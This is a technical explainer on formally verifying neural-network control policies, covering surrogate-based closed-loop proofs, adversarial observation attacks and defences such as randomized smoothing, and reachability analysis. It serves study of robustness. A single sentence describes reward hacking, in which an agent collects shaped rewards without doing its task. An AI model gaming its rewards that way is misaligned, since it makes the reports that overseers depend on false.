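In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues resolved every cell of the greyscale benchmark at 20 decisions a second, using the same GAN as a surrogate. They verified 6,536 cells and falsified 3,464 in 1,043 GPU-hours. They also worked on the colour version, for which nobody had reported results at this rate. Its GAN has 3.86 million parameters, and the resulting problem didn't fit in the memory of an H100, a high-end graphics processor. They replaced the GAN with their world model, which has about 29,000 parameters, and resolved over 80% of the cells in 550 GPU-hours.

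Their procedure first looks for crashes and then applies a series of analyses to the cells that remain:

| Stage | What it does | Greyscale cells decided | Colour cells decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | Simulates thousands of runs from each cell | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Forward analysis | Bounds the possible states one decision at a time | 2,208 | 305 |
| Refinement | Tunes the bounds and splits cells into smaller ones | 551 | 156 |
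| Symbolic analysis | Bounds several decisions together | 3 | 0 |
| Backward analysis | Works back from collisions to the states that could lead to them | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Unresolved | – | 0 | 1,825 |

Backward analysis contributed most because, with it, the verifier does not have to follow the car until it stops. Suppose forward analysis shows that after two seconds the car is at least 15 m from the obstacle and moving at no more than 6 m/s. Even without braking, the car would stop within about 7.3 m, so it cannot hit the obstacle. The verifier can end the proof there, before its bounds become looser.

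Symbolic analysis decided only three cells, although analysing several decisions together had greatly improved the earlier method. Akinwande and colleagues don't yet know why symbolic analysis contributed so little.

The hardest cells took most of the computing time. On the greyscale version, the first 80% of the cells took 160 GPU-hours and the rest took about 880. On the colour version, the procedure hasn't yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved cells. If the computing time follows the same pattern, finishing them will bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours.

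In most of the 3,464 falsified cells, no policy could have prevented every crash, so the count doesn't show that this policy drives badly. Under the benchmark's equations, roughly 3,300 cells contain a state from which even immediate full braking would be too late.

A more serious limitation of the greyscale result is that it covers little variation. The verifier allows each of the GAN's four latents to vary by only ±0.01. Cai and colleagues list these latents as normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so all four would fall within ±0.01 in only about one draw in 250 million. Unless the generator produces much the same images whatever the latents' values, the proof leaves out nearly all the variation that the GAN learned. The colour result covers fewer cells, but it includes every altitude of the sun from the horizon to directly overhead.

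### Why attention layers are harder

Akinwande and colleagues replaced the attention layer in the colour version's original perception network with a convolutional design. A convolutional layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers and adds up the results, so a verifier can represent it exactly. An attention layer calculates from the image how strongly each part should influence the others, so it multiplies uncertain quantities by one another. It also uses exponentials and division.

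A verifier can overestimate the range of a product if it treats related factors as unrelated. For example, if x lies between 1 and 3, then x(4 − x) lies between 3 and 4. But x and 4 − x each range from 1 to 3, so multiplying their ranges gives 1 to 9. Better bounds reduce this error, but finding efficient ones for attention layers remains an open problem.

To measure the cost, Akinwande and colleagues gave three perception networks about 10 GPU-hours each, starting with the same block of cells:

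| Perception network | Parameters | Cells verified | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Small attention network | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Attention network of the original size | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.166 m |

The two smaller networks are about equally accurate, so the difference between them comes mainly from the attention layer. The largest network estimates distances more than twice as accurately as either, but the verifier processes only a twelfth as many cells with it as with the convolutional network. An engineer may therefore have to choose between a more accurate system and one that is easier to verify.

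The earlier experiments support the same conclusion. At 10 decisions a second, Cai and colleagues verified about 5,700 cells with each type of network. This took about 3,600 hours of computation for the network with attention and 374 for the convolutional one, but the network with attention also used colour images and had many more convolutional layers.

### Splitting cells by their effect on actions

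Splitting cells better can save much of this computation. Geng and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a verifier may be unable to classify a cell as safe or unsafe. A mixed cell contains both safe and unsafe states, so it needs splitting along the boundary between them. A loose cell contains only safe states or only unsafe ones, but the verifier's bounds are too wide to show it.

Before verification starts, a Gaussian process is fitted to the results of 1,000 simulated runs. This statistical model predicts how safe each starting state is and how uncertain that prediction is. If the model predicts that a cell contains both safe and unsafe states, the program splits the cell along the variable that changes the prediction most.

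The program treats other unresolved cells as loose and splits them by their effect on the policy's actions:

1. For each state variable, it tentatively cuts the cell in half.
2. It simulates a run from the centre of each half and adds up the differences between the two runs' actions.
3. It makes the cut that produced the largest total difference.

If two halves lead to very different actions, separating them should narrow the range of actions the verifier has to consider in each. Using whole runs matters because some variables don't appear in the current image. In the CartPole task, a policy balances a pole on a moving cart. The image shows the cart's position and the pole's angle but not how fast either is changing. The cart's speed does, however, affect all the later images.

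In CartPole, the pole had to stay within 12 degrees of upright for 20 steps. With 800 seconds of computing time, halving all four variables at every split left 21.88% of the starting region unknown. The action-guided rule reduced this to 8.18%. A rule based only on the current image never split on the cart's speed and left 86.11% unknown.

The predictions and simulations only guide the search, and a sound verifier still has to prove every verdict. But the rule doesn't solve the problem of scale. On a braking task with four variables, it left 55.55% of the starting region unknown, compared with 60.96% for the next best rule.

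### From the surrogate to the camera

The main objection to all these proofs is that they apply to the surrogate, not the camera. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their world model to the camera it replaces, and Geng and colleagues limit their certificates to the surrogate system. Cai and colleagues present their proofs as an addition to simulation and testing, not as evidence of safety in the real world. The images in these experiments also came from simulators, so there is a second gap, between the simulated scene and a real road.

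Measures of image quality can't close either gap. Akinwande and colleagues compared their surrogates with simulated images held out of training, using a structural-similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. In colour, their world model scored 0.823 and the GAN 0.489. In greyscale, the scores were 0.713 and 0.449, yet the complete greyscale result relies on the GAN. These scores are averages, but a proof has to cover every image, and a surrogate could score well without ever producing the kind of glare that hides the obstacle.

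One possible remedy is to let every pixel differ from the surrogate's image by up to a fixed margin. The proof then also holds for the real camera if its images always stay within that margin. But an engineer can only estimate the margin from samples, and a wide margin loosens the verifier's bounds.

Failures found in a world model are easier to transfer to the real system than proofs are, because an engineer can recreate a failing run there and see whether the failure recurs. Akinwande and colleagues also cite evidence that such failures can carry over to the real world.

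An experiment by Miao and colleagues suggests that a safety method can fail when its model of perception is incomplete. While a simulated car was driving, their program used a perception contract in reverse to estimate which states could have produced each camera reading, and the controller acted on the most dangerous one. The method prevented safety violations in 33 of 45 cruise-control scenarios where perception errors had previously caused them, and increased the average completion time by only 2.8%. The researchers attribute the 12 failures to gaps in conformance, meaning that the set of states learned from data sometimes left out the true one.

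Statistics can be used to estimate the size of such gaps. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) count how often the perception software makes errors of each size in each group of states, and turn these counts into confidence intervals. For example, if 10 out of 1,000 test images give a dangerous error, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.5% to 1.8%. A model checker then uses the worst rates within the intervals to calculate the lowest possible probability of a safe run.

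The result is a guarantee with two levels, such as 95% confidence that at least 99% of runs are safe. If the system moves to a new environment, engineers collect new data there and calculate the probability that its error rates still fall within the original intervals. If that probability is only 60%, their confidence in the 99% figure also drops to 60%. This lets engineers measure how well the model matches the camera, but the guarantee becomes probabilistic and needs data from wherever the system will operate.

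This method can make the system look safer than it is. Peper and colleagues recommend summarising confidence in a new environment with the median over all groups of states, because groups with little data would otherwise dominate. A change that affects fewer than half the groups may then barely alter the result, even if those groups are the most dangerous.

The method also treats the conditions at each step as a fresh random draw, whereas real conditions persist. In the earlier example of a faulty brake line, three independent failures, each with a probability of 1%, had a one in a million chance of all occurring. But if a low sun causes camera errors on 1% of trips and stays low throughout, the probability of three errors in a row is 1%.

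## What happens when observations are noisy or manipulated?

The camera errors in the previous section had natural causes, such as a low sun. Someone who wants the car to crash can also cause errors on purpose, by tampering with the sensor's data or by changing what the sensor sees. These problems affect different parts of the closed loop:

s' = f(s, policy(observation(s)))

| Problem | Example | What changes in the loop |
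|---|---|---|
| Random noise | The rangefinder is off by a few metres | The output of observation(s), by chance |
| Altered input | An attacker adds up to 18 m to the reading on its way to the policy | The policy's input, by choice but within a fixed bound |
| Altered world | An angled mirror in front of the obstacle sends the laser beam to a wall further away | The state s, which the sensor then measures correctly |

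Noise and altered inputs don't change the true state, so they can do harm only through the car's actions. The Go adversaries described earlier altered the world itself by steering the game into misleading positions, which KataGo saw correctly. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) distinguishes both kinds of attack from changes to the physics f, such as those caused by a wet road.

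Readings altered by an attacker are much more dangerous than random noise of the same size. Suppose the braking car is 222 m from the obstacle at 48 m/s. With correct readings, it brakes fully eight times and stops with 6 m to spare. If the first or last of the eight readings is 18 m too long, the car coasts for a second and hits the obstacle. The same error in any of the other six changes nothing, because x stays above 1 and the car still brakes fully. If random noise adds 18 m to one reading in a thousand, about one run in 500 ends in a crash. An attacker who can alter only one reading per run will choose the first or the last and cause a crash every time.

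Averaging distance readings helps only against noise. If the errors are independent, the mean of four readings has half the typical error of one. But if an attacker adds 18 m to all four, the mean also increases by 18 m.

### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gave the standard model of altered inputs. A state-adversarial Markov decision process adds to an ordinary one a perturbation set B(s) for each state s, which contains every state the attacker can make s look like. For the car, B(s) might contain every state with the same speed and a distance within 18 m of the true distance.

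The attacker is a function that picks a false state ŝ from B(s). The policy acts on ŝ, while the reward and the next state depend on the true s. A POMDP can't represent this, because its observation probabilities are fixed in advance and the attacker chooses whatever is worst for the policy. The value of a fixed policy π under the strongest attack satisfies a modified Bellman equation:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a | ŝ) Σ P(s' | s, a) [R(s, a) + γV(s')]

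The outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. If we start from any guess for V and repeatedly apply the right-hand side, the estimates converge to the correct values.

Finding the best policy is harder than evaluating a given one. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, each of three states has one action that earns a point and one that earns nothing. With γ = 0.99, a policy that always chooses correctly earns a discounted total of 100. If the attacker can make any state look like any other, the same policy always chooses wrongly and earns 0. A policy that ignores its observations and picks actions at random earns 50, with or without an attacker.

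In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one, but this example shows that this need not hold when there is an attacker. There may also be no single best policy, because protecting one state can mean doing worse in another.

### How one altered action affects a whole run

An obvious defence is to make each action robust, so that no permitted change to the input alters it much. Zhang and colleagues proved a limit on how much value an attacker can then destroy:

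loss ≤ 2(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) × Rmax × D

Here Rmax is the largest possible absolute reward for one step, and D is the largest change in the action probabilities that the attacker can cause in any state. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of Rmax is 19,802. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, so the limit is informative only if D is below about 0.5%.

The factor is this large because an altered action changes every later state. Suppose an attacker can weaken the car's braking by at most 10%, from 6 to 5.4. If the attacker does this at any one of the eight steps, the car still stops with at least 1.2 m to spare. If the attacker does it at every step, the car needs 237.6 m to stop and has only 222 m. Limiting each action to a small change therefore doesn't ensure a small loss over the run.

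A guarantee that the actions don't change at all is more useful, because if the physics is deterministic and every action in a run stays the same, the whole run does too. But the guarantee for a run covers only errors that every step can tolerate. At the car's eight readings, the action remains full braking for errors of up to 13, 31, 43, 49, 49, 43, 31 and 13 m, so the guarantee for the run covers errors of up to 13 m, even though six of the eight actions tolerate 31 m or more.

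### Certifying each action

The linear bounds described earlier can show that an action stays the same throughout B(s). Zhang and colleagues also used such bounds in training, penalizing the largest change in action that an attacker could cause. They tested the result on Atari games, allowing the attacker to change every pixel by 1/255 of the brightness range, which is too little to see.

| Game | Ordinary agent: score | Ordinary agent: under attack | Robust agent: score | Robust agent: under attack | Robust agent: certified actions |
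|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −21 | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 34 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| Bank Heist | 1,308 | 56 | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98.4% |

The attack lowered the ordinary Pong agent's score from the best possible to the worst. The robust agent kept its score, and because the method certified all its actions, that score was guaranteed. In Bank Heist, 1.6% of the robust agent's actions were uncertified, so its total score had no guarantee. In a fourth game, Road Runner, the robust agent also kept its score under attack, but the method certified only 47.5% of its actions.

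Robust training lowered scores without attacks by about 12% in Freeway and 6% in Bank Heist. But on a simulated walking task with 376 state variables, it raised the score without attacks from 5,271 to 6,624. The strongest of five attacks reduced the robustly trained agent's score to 6,074 and the ordinary agent's to 884.

Simply training an agent on attacked inputs worked much worse. In Pong, it lowered the ordinary score to 10 and left the score under attack at −21. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes why this kind of training is hard. Attacks that are too strong make the task unsolvable, so the agent learns nothing from its rewards, while attacks that are too weak don't make it robust. In tests on robot controllers in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), a penalty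 like Zhang and colleagues' again helped, while adversarial training gave inconsistent protection.

Another early method, CARRL, changes how the agent chooses its actions. It considers every state within a fixed distance of the observed one, calculates a lower bound on each action's estimated value over those states, and takes the action with the highest lower bound (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026, *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*). But the bound applies to the network's estimate of the value, which may be wrong.

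### Randomized smoothing

Linear bounds become loose for large networks. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it needs only the policy's outputs. In its simplest form, it has three steps:

1. Make many copies of the observation and add random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the policy on every copy.
3. Take the action that the policy chose most often.

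Changing the original observation slightly shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, and most of the copies are as likely as before. The vote shares therefore can't change much. If the winning action has a share p₁ and the runner-up p₂, the winner stays the same for every change smaller than

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The size of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the observation. If a car can only brake or coast, σ is 10 m, and braking gets 90% of the votes, then r is 12.8 m. Because the vote shares come from a finite sample, the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

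Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, introduced a version of randomized smoothing for reinforcement learning that averages each action's estimated value instead of counting votes. They point out that raising the noise level σ makes the averages less sensitive to an attack but also blurs the difference between good and bad actions. In their tests, agents playing Freeway tolerated a σ of up to 1.0, while the suitable range in Pong was about 0.01 to 0.03.

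### Certifying the total reward

In 2021, two groups used smoothing to certify the total reward in reinforcement-learning tasks. A year earlier, Zhang and colleagues had considered this impossible for most such tasks.

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) adds noise to each observation once and lets the policy act on the result. An attack may then change individual actions, but only the outcome of the run matters. The paper uses Pong to show why this helps, since an agent's actions matter much more when the ball is approaching its paddle than when the ball is far away. The car is similar because only two of its eight readings are critical.

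The attacker has a budget B for the whole run, which limits the Euclidean length of all its changes taken together. If the smoothed policy achieves some result with probability p when nobody attacks, then under any attack within the budget it achieves that result with a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

This is hard to prove because an attacker can react to everything that has happened so far, including the noise. Kumar and colleagues first show that an attacker gains nothing by acting at random. They then show that no attack can push the probability below the worst case for a very simple attack, which uses the whole budget to change a single number in the first observation. That attack shifts one normal distribution by B, which gives the formula.

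For the car at 222 m and 48 m/s, let σ be 5 m and let the result be a stop without a collision. The car achieves this in at least 99.5% of runs when nobody attacks. The formula then guarantees:

| Attacker's budget for the run | Guaranteed probability of a safe stop |
|---|---|
| 5 m | 94% |
| 10 m | 72% |
| 15 m | 34% |

These guarantees are close to the actual safety rates. When an attacker adds 10 m to the first reading, the car stays safe in about three-quarters of runs, only slightly more than the guaranteed 72%. Raising σ to 10 m would halve B/σ, but the noise in the first reading would then be enough to cause a crash in about 9% of runs, even without an attacker. Without smoothing or an attacker, the car never crashes from this state.

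Wu and colleagues consider an attacker who can make a change of size ε at every step. Over H steps, these changes have a combined length of ε√H, which replaces B. Changing a hundred readings by 1 m each therefore counts as much as changing one reading by 10 m. For deterministic environments, they also developed a search method that works out which actions the attacker could force at each step, follows every branch and finds the lowest total reward. In Pong, the method gave a useful guarantee only against very small attacks.

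In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, the smoothed agents had higher guaranteed scores in Pong and CartPole, a pole-balancing task, than undefended agents achieved under attack. But these Pong games ended after one point, or roughly 100 steps, and the guarantees did not carry over to full-length games.

### What later work changed

Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, found that the earlier smoothed agents scored much lower than ordinary ones when nobody attacked, and were hardly more robust when somebody did. Researchers had overestimated their robustness by testing them with attacks that ignored the smoothing noise. Sun and colleagues trained a network to remove the noise before the observation reaches the policy, which improved the ordinary scores. They also designed an attack that takes the noise into account, and tested it on their own agent with changes of up to 0.05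 per pixel:

| Game | No attack | Standard attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 |
| Road Runner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 |

Under the strongest attacks, Sun and colleagues' agents still scored about twice as high on average as earlier smoothed agents. The results don't contradict the certificates, which cover smaller changes, but they show that surviving one attack is weak evidence of robustness. The standard attack barely affected the Freeway agent, while another existing attack cut its score to 19.8 and the new one to 6.6.

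Later research has raised the guaranteed scores. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) train the policy to widen the gap between the estimated values of the best action and the runner-up, which makes the smoothed action easier to certify. Widening the gap directly made the value estimates too high, so the policy instead learns to imitate a second network trained in the usual way. In one version of CartPole, this doubled the guaranteed score for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. The gains were smaller in Atari games. Training took about twice as long in most tasks, for example 13.8 GPU-hours instead of 7 for a simulated driving task. *CAMP in the Odyssey* also reports that, with smoothing in general, guaranteed scores fall quickly towards zero as the budget grows and are well below the same agent's scores without noise.

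A guarantee on the average reward can still hide rare disasters. In the first section's example, a 1,000-point collision in one run out of 100,000 lowered the average by only a hundredth of a point. Li and colleagues therefore certify a different quantity, building on *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which finds a lower bound on the average directly by optimisation. For a total reward X, they use

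(1/β) × ln E[exp(βX)]

where E is the average over runs and β is a negative number. When β is close to zero, this is roughly the average plus β/2 times the variance, so it penalises unpredictable results. With β = −0.01, the same rare collision lowers the score by about 20 points instead of a hundredth of a point.

Li and colleagues found that training with a similar penalty generally raised the guaranteed scores, especially against larger attacks, but too strong a penalty lowered them because the policies became overcautious. They tested this on three small tasks: CartPole, landing a simulated spacecraft and deciding when to replace a machine. Their calculation assumes that the attacker alters only the first observation.

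### Weather, glare and misleading objects

The changes these certificates cover are tiny compared with those in ordinary weather. The Atari agents see frames of 84 × 84 pixels, so brightening every pixel in one frame by one level out of 255 is a change with a Euclidean length of √(84 × 84) = 84 levels. Wang, Moore and colleagues report the clearest gains in Pong for budgets between about 11 and 64 levels for the entire game. An attacker with such a budget couldn't brighten even one whole frame by a single level. A cloud that darkened every pixel by 20 levels would use up 1,680 levels of budget in each frame.

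Allowing larger changes to each pixel doesn't solve this. A bound that permits a uniform change of 20 levels also permits every other pattern of changes up to that size, including patterns that completely hide a faint obstacle. The policy would have to be safe against all of them, though weather would never produce most of them. Recent defences still have this limitation. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) assumes that the agent knows the attacker's bound, or an upper limit on it, during training. It explicitly excludes attacks that change an image's meaning and go beyond that bound.

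An alternative is to bound physical causes instead of pixels, as the world model in the previous section did with the sun's altitude. Training can use the same idea. In adversarial domain randomization, the attacker chooses physical properties of the environment from a permitted set, usually once per run. For the car, these could include fog density or road grip. This protects the agent only against changes in the properties the engineer listed.

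Another alternative is a perception contract, which bounds the error in the final reading, whatever its cause. Someone then has to show that errors stay within that bound, which is hardest when an attacker chooses the conditions. For example, the mirror in front of the obstacle can make the reading too long by any amount, depending on how far away the wall is. If the car's only information about distance comes from the rangefinder, it can be sure of avoiding a collision only by braking fully whatever the reading, and it then fails the requirement to stop near the obstacle. A useful guarantee therefore needs a limit on what an attacker can do to the world, or a second sensor that the same trick doesn't fool.

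## Why do guarantees weaken over longer horizons?

Long runs cause two separate problems. During training, an agent may not learn to avoid harm that comes long after the action that caused it. During verification, the computed bounds grow looser with every step, until they can no longer rule out harm even for a perfectly safe policy.

### Discounting

With a discount factor of γ, a reward k steps ahead counts for γᵏ of its full size. If γ is 0.99, a harm of 100 points that comes 500 steps from now weighs

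100 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.66

An agent trained on this return would accept the harm to gain a single point now. The more often the agent acts, the sooner this matters. The braking car makes one decision a second, so 500 steps take over eight minutes. In the emergency-braking benchmark, the agent makes 20 decisions a second, so 500 steps take 25 seconds, and a harm 3.4 seconds away gets half the weight of an immediate one.

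Raising γ to 0.999 increases the weight of the same harm to 61, but it also makes training harder, because the value of a state then depends on roughly the next 1,000 steps instead of the next 100. If the agent's estimate of each step's reward is off by up to ε, its estimate of the value can be off by as much as ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε when γ is 0.99 and 1,000ε when γ is 0.999.

A safety specification has no discount. A collision at step 500 violates it just as much as a collision at step 1.

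### Credit assignment

Even an agent that gives later harm its full weight has to learn which of its actions caused that harm. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. In the first section, a car that started 240 m away at 48 m/s coasted once, then braked fully six times and still crashed, and the coasting was its only mistake.

Some training methods adjust the probability of every action in a run according to the total reward that followed it. All seven actions came before the collision, so these methods make full braking less likely as well as coasting. The difference between the two shows up only over many runs, because cars that brake at 240 m don't crash. Longer runs contain more actions that didn't cause the collision, so more runs are needed to identify the one that did.

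Other methods learn a value function through the Bellman equation, which updates the value of each state from the value of the next. The first crash lowers only the value of the last state before it, when the car is 12 m away and moving at 18 m/s. A second identical crash lowers the value of the state before that. If the program updates states in the order the car visits them, the penalty needs seven runs to reach the decision at 240 m. It would need about 500 runs to reach a mistake made 500 steps before the harm. Practical algorithms reduce the number of runs by replaying stored steps or combining the rewards of several steps in one update.

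In *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Jothimurugan (2023) names sparse rewards as one reason training scales badly to long tasks. A reward is sparse if the agent receives it only when it finishes the whole task or reaches a bad state. Designers can add rewards for intermediate progress, but poorly chosen ones lead to reward hacking, in which the agent collects the rewards without doing the task.

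Long tasks can be hard to learn even with frequent rewards. Jothimurugan trained single networks of several sizes to drive a simulated racing car around a whole track, and none safely completed a lap. Separate networks quickly learned to drive the 90-degree and 120-degree turns. A single network might have learned the whole track if it had been larger or had a different reward, but splitting up the track required less tuning by experts.

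### Small risks add up

If a system has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at each step, the chance that it fails at least once in 10,000 steps is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Discounting removes most of this risk from the agent's objective. With γ = 0.99, the expected discounted harm is only about 1% of the harm's full size, even though the failure is more likely than not.

To keep the risk of failure over a 10,000-step run below 1%, the chance of failure at each step must be about one in a million. By the rule of three, supporting that figure takes 3 million steps without a failure, the equivalent of 300 complete runs. If failures are not independent, a limit of 1 in 10,000 per step guarantees almost nothing about the whole run, because the chance of at least one failure could be anywhere from 0.01%, if all the failures fall in the same few runs, to 100%.

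Over an unlimited horizon, even the smallest risk per step matters. A machine that fails once in N steps on average is certain to fail eventually. But for any fixed amount of training data, if N is large enough, the data will probably look the same as data from an identical-looking machine that never fails. Jothimurugan proves that no learning algorithm can have a probably approximately correct guarantee for safety specifications with an unlimited horizon. Algorithms that do have guarantees for such specifications need extra information, such as the smallest nonzero probability of any transition.

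A proof that covers every possible outcome avoids this problem, because if the chance of failure is zero at each step, it is also zero over the whole run. But such a proof gets harder to find as the run gets longer.

### How reachable sets grow

To check a whole run, a verifier usually calculates the reachable set, which contains all the states the closed loop can be in after a given number of steps. The exact set is rarely practical to compute, so the verifier encloses it in a simpler shape and uses that shape as the starting point for the next step.

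The simplest shape is a box, which stores one range for each variable. Suppose the braking car starts between 60 and 70 m from the obstacle at 10 to 12 m/s. At each step, the verifier subtracts the highest speed from the lowest distance and the lowest speed from the highest distance. It then works out the range of possible braking strengths and subtracts it from the speeds in the same way. The last column follows one real car that starts at 60 m and 12 m/s, the nearest and fastest corner of the box.

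| Step | Distances in the box (m) | Speeds in the box (m/s) | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 to 70 | 10 to 12 | 60 m, 12 m/s |
| 1 | 48 to 60 | 10 to 12 | 48 m, 12 m/s |
| 2 | 36 to 50 | 4 to 12 | 36 m, 6 m/s |
| 3 | 24 to 46 | 0 to 12 | 30 m, 6 m/s |
| 4 | 12 to 46 | 0 to 12 | 24 m, 6 m/s |
| 5 | 0 to 46 | 0 to 12 | 18 m, 0 m/s |

At step 5 the box includes a distance of 0, so the verifier can't exclude a collision. But a later section proves that no car from this region ever hits the obstacle.

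The error arises because a box doesn't record which distances go with which speeds. At step 2, the only car that can be 36 m away is the one that was at 48 m and 12 m/s a second earlier, braked fully, and is now going 6 m/s. But the box also contains a car at 36 m that is still going 12 m/s. The lower limit on distance is then calculated from this imaginary car, which never brakes and so reaches the obstacle.

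More careful arithmetic within each step hardly helps. If the verifier found the exact range of both variables at every step but still stored them as a box, the lowest distance would be 4.9 m at step 5 and −3.7 m at step 6, so the proof would still fail, just one second later.

Researchers call this build-up of error the wrapping effect. For example, a square might turn by 45 degrees at every step without changing size. The smallest upright box around the turned square has twice its area. If the verifier continues from a new box at each step, the area doubles every time, and after ten steps the computed set has 1,024 times the area of the true square.

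*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) measures the effect by comparing two ways of computing the states from which a system could become unsafe. NNV 2.0, used with one box per step, produced sets 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as those from a method that works on a fixed grid of states, and the ratio rose with the horizon. The grid method avoids this error because it doesn't wrap sets in simple shapes, but the curse of dimensionality limits it to small systems.

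### Richer shapes

A shape that captures how variables depend on one another gives tighter results than a box. After one second, the states the car can actually be in form a parallelogram, with distances from 50 to 60 m at 10 m/s and from 48 to 58 m at 12 m/s. The box in the table contains this parallelogram but has a fifth more area, made up entirely of states the car cannot reach.

A zonotope, a shape built by adding line segments together, can represent this parallelogram exactly. In higher dimensions, a zonotope can have many pairs of parallel faces. Polynomial zonotopes can also have curved edges. Taylor models, another common choice, express the current state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus a small range for the remaining error.

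These shapes take more computation, especially when the state has many variables. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues compared their verifier CLIPPER, which reports boxes, with CORA, which uses polynomial zonotopes. CORA gave no conclusive result for an aircraft with 12 state variables or a rotating body with six, while CLIPPER handled them in 15 and 4 seconds. CORA was faster on the unicycle model, a simplified car whose state consists of two position coordinates, heading and speed. Reachable sets rotate as this car turns, and CORA needed 13 seconds while CLIPPER needed 79.

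### Splitting the starting region

Smaller boxes contain fewer impossible combinations. If the verifier divides the car's starting distances and speeds into four equal ranges each, it has 16 boxes to follow, and none of them includes a collision at step 5. The box that starts at 60 to 62.5 m and 11.5 to 12 m/s ends between 18 and 23 m from the obstacle, and its lower limit is exactly where the real car in the table stops.

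For some of the other boxes, the guarantee fails at step 6. The box that starts at 60 to 62.5 m and 10 to 10.5 m/s, for example, has a lower limit of 7.5 m at step 5 and −3 m at step 6. Some of its cars brake after the first second and some don't, so the calculation again includes an imaginary car that never brakes. Splitting the boxes further would postpone the problem, but the number of boxes soon becomes unmanageable for a system with many variables.

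CLIPPER can also split the reachable set partway through a run, where the looseness arises. When Akinwande and colleagues tested this on two benchmarks with a limit of 96 pieces, the final sets were 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than with splitting only the starting region, and the calculation took 15 to 25% longer.

### Analysing several steps together

Instead of summarising the state after each step, a verifier can carry formulas in the starting values d₀ and v₀ through several steps. No car in the example brakes at step 0. At step 1, the policy's internal quantity x is therefore

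x = v₀ − 0.2(d₀ − v₀) = 1.2v₀ − 0.2d₀

This lies between −2 and 2.4. Throughout that range, the braking strength is at least 2.5x, a straight line of the kind that earlier sections used to enclose a ReLU. The distance at step 3 is d₀ − 3v₀ plus the braking strength at step 1, so

distance at step 3 ≥ d₀ − 3v₀ + 2.5(1.2v₀ − 0.2d₀) = 0.5d₀

The speed cancels, and since d₀ is at least 60 m, every car is still at least 30 m away. The real car in the table is 30 m away at that point, so 30 m is the exact minimum, whereas the boxes gave 24 m.

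The cancellation works because the formula keeps the fact that faster cars brake harder. Researchers call this approach symbolic analysis, and they call the step-by-step use of boxes concrete analysis. Symbolic analysis has to handle all the networks and physics of several steps at once, so the problem grows with the number of steps. It also needs boxes to start with, because the straight lines around each ReLU depend on the range of its input, and very loose boxes produce very loose lines. CLIPPER therefore calculates boxes for the whole run first and uses symbolic analysis only where the boxes are not enough to prove the property.

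Older tools that do similar reasoning with mixed-integer programming are much slower. On the unicycle, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, while one of these tools took more than an hour and another took four and a half hours.

### Working backwards from the unsafe states

Forward analysis determines which states the system can reach. Backward analysis starts with the unsafe states and finds the earlier states that could lead to them. If no permitted starting state is unsafe or could lead to an unsafe state, the system is safe.

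*Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) gives an example where backward analysis succeeds and forward analysis fails. A robot passes an obstacle on the left from some starting points and on the right from others. Forward analysis encloses both routes in a single shape, which also covers the obstacle between them. Working backwards from the obstacle, the verifier finds that only states outside the starting region could lead to a collision.

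A neural network can't simply be run in reverse, because many inputs can produce the same output. The braking car, for example, coasts from any state in which x is 0 or less. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) gives this as the reason backward analysis is much harder for learned controllers than for classical ones, where it takes little more than a change of variables.

Verifiers can get around this by searching for the backward set, which contains all inputs whose outputs lead to the target set. The first estimate is usually far too large because the search has to cover the system's whole operating range. Repeating the search within the previous estimate shrinks it. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) used this method in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* to reduce the volume of the backward set by a factor of about 200 for the rotating body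 with six variables.

Their method, FaBRIC, combines the forward and backward directions so that neither has to cover the whole horizon. In the braking-car example, at speeds up to 12 m/s, a car that brakes fully covers at most 12 + 6 = 18 m in two seconds. A car that doesn't brake fully under this policy can hit the obstacle within two seconds only if it is less than 3.4 m away. The two backward steps therefore show that only cars within 18 m are in danger of colliding in that time. The forward boxes are loose, but they put every car at least 24 m away at step 3, so none can collide by step 5. Five forward steps alone could not prove this.

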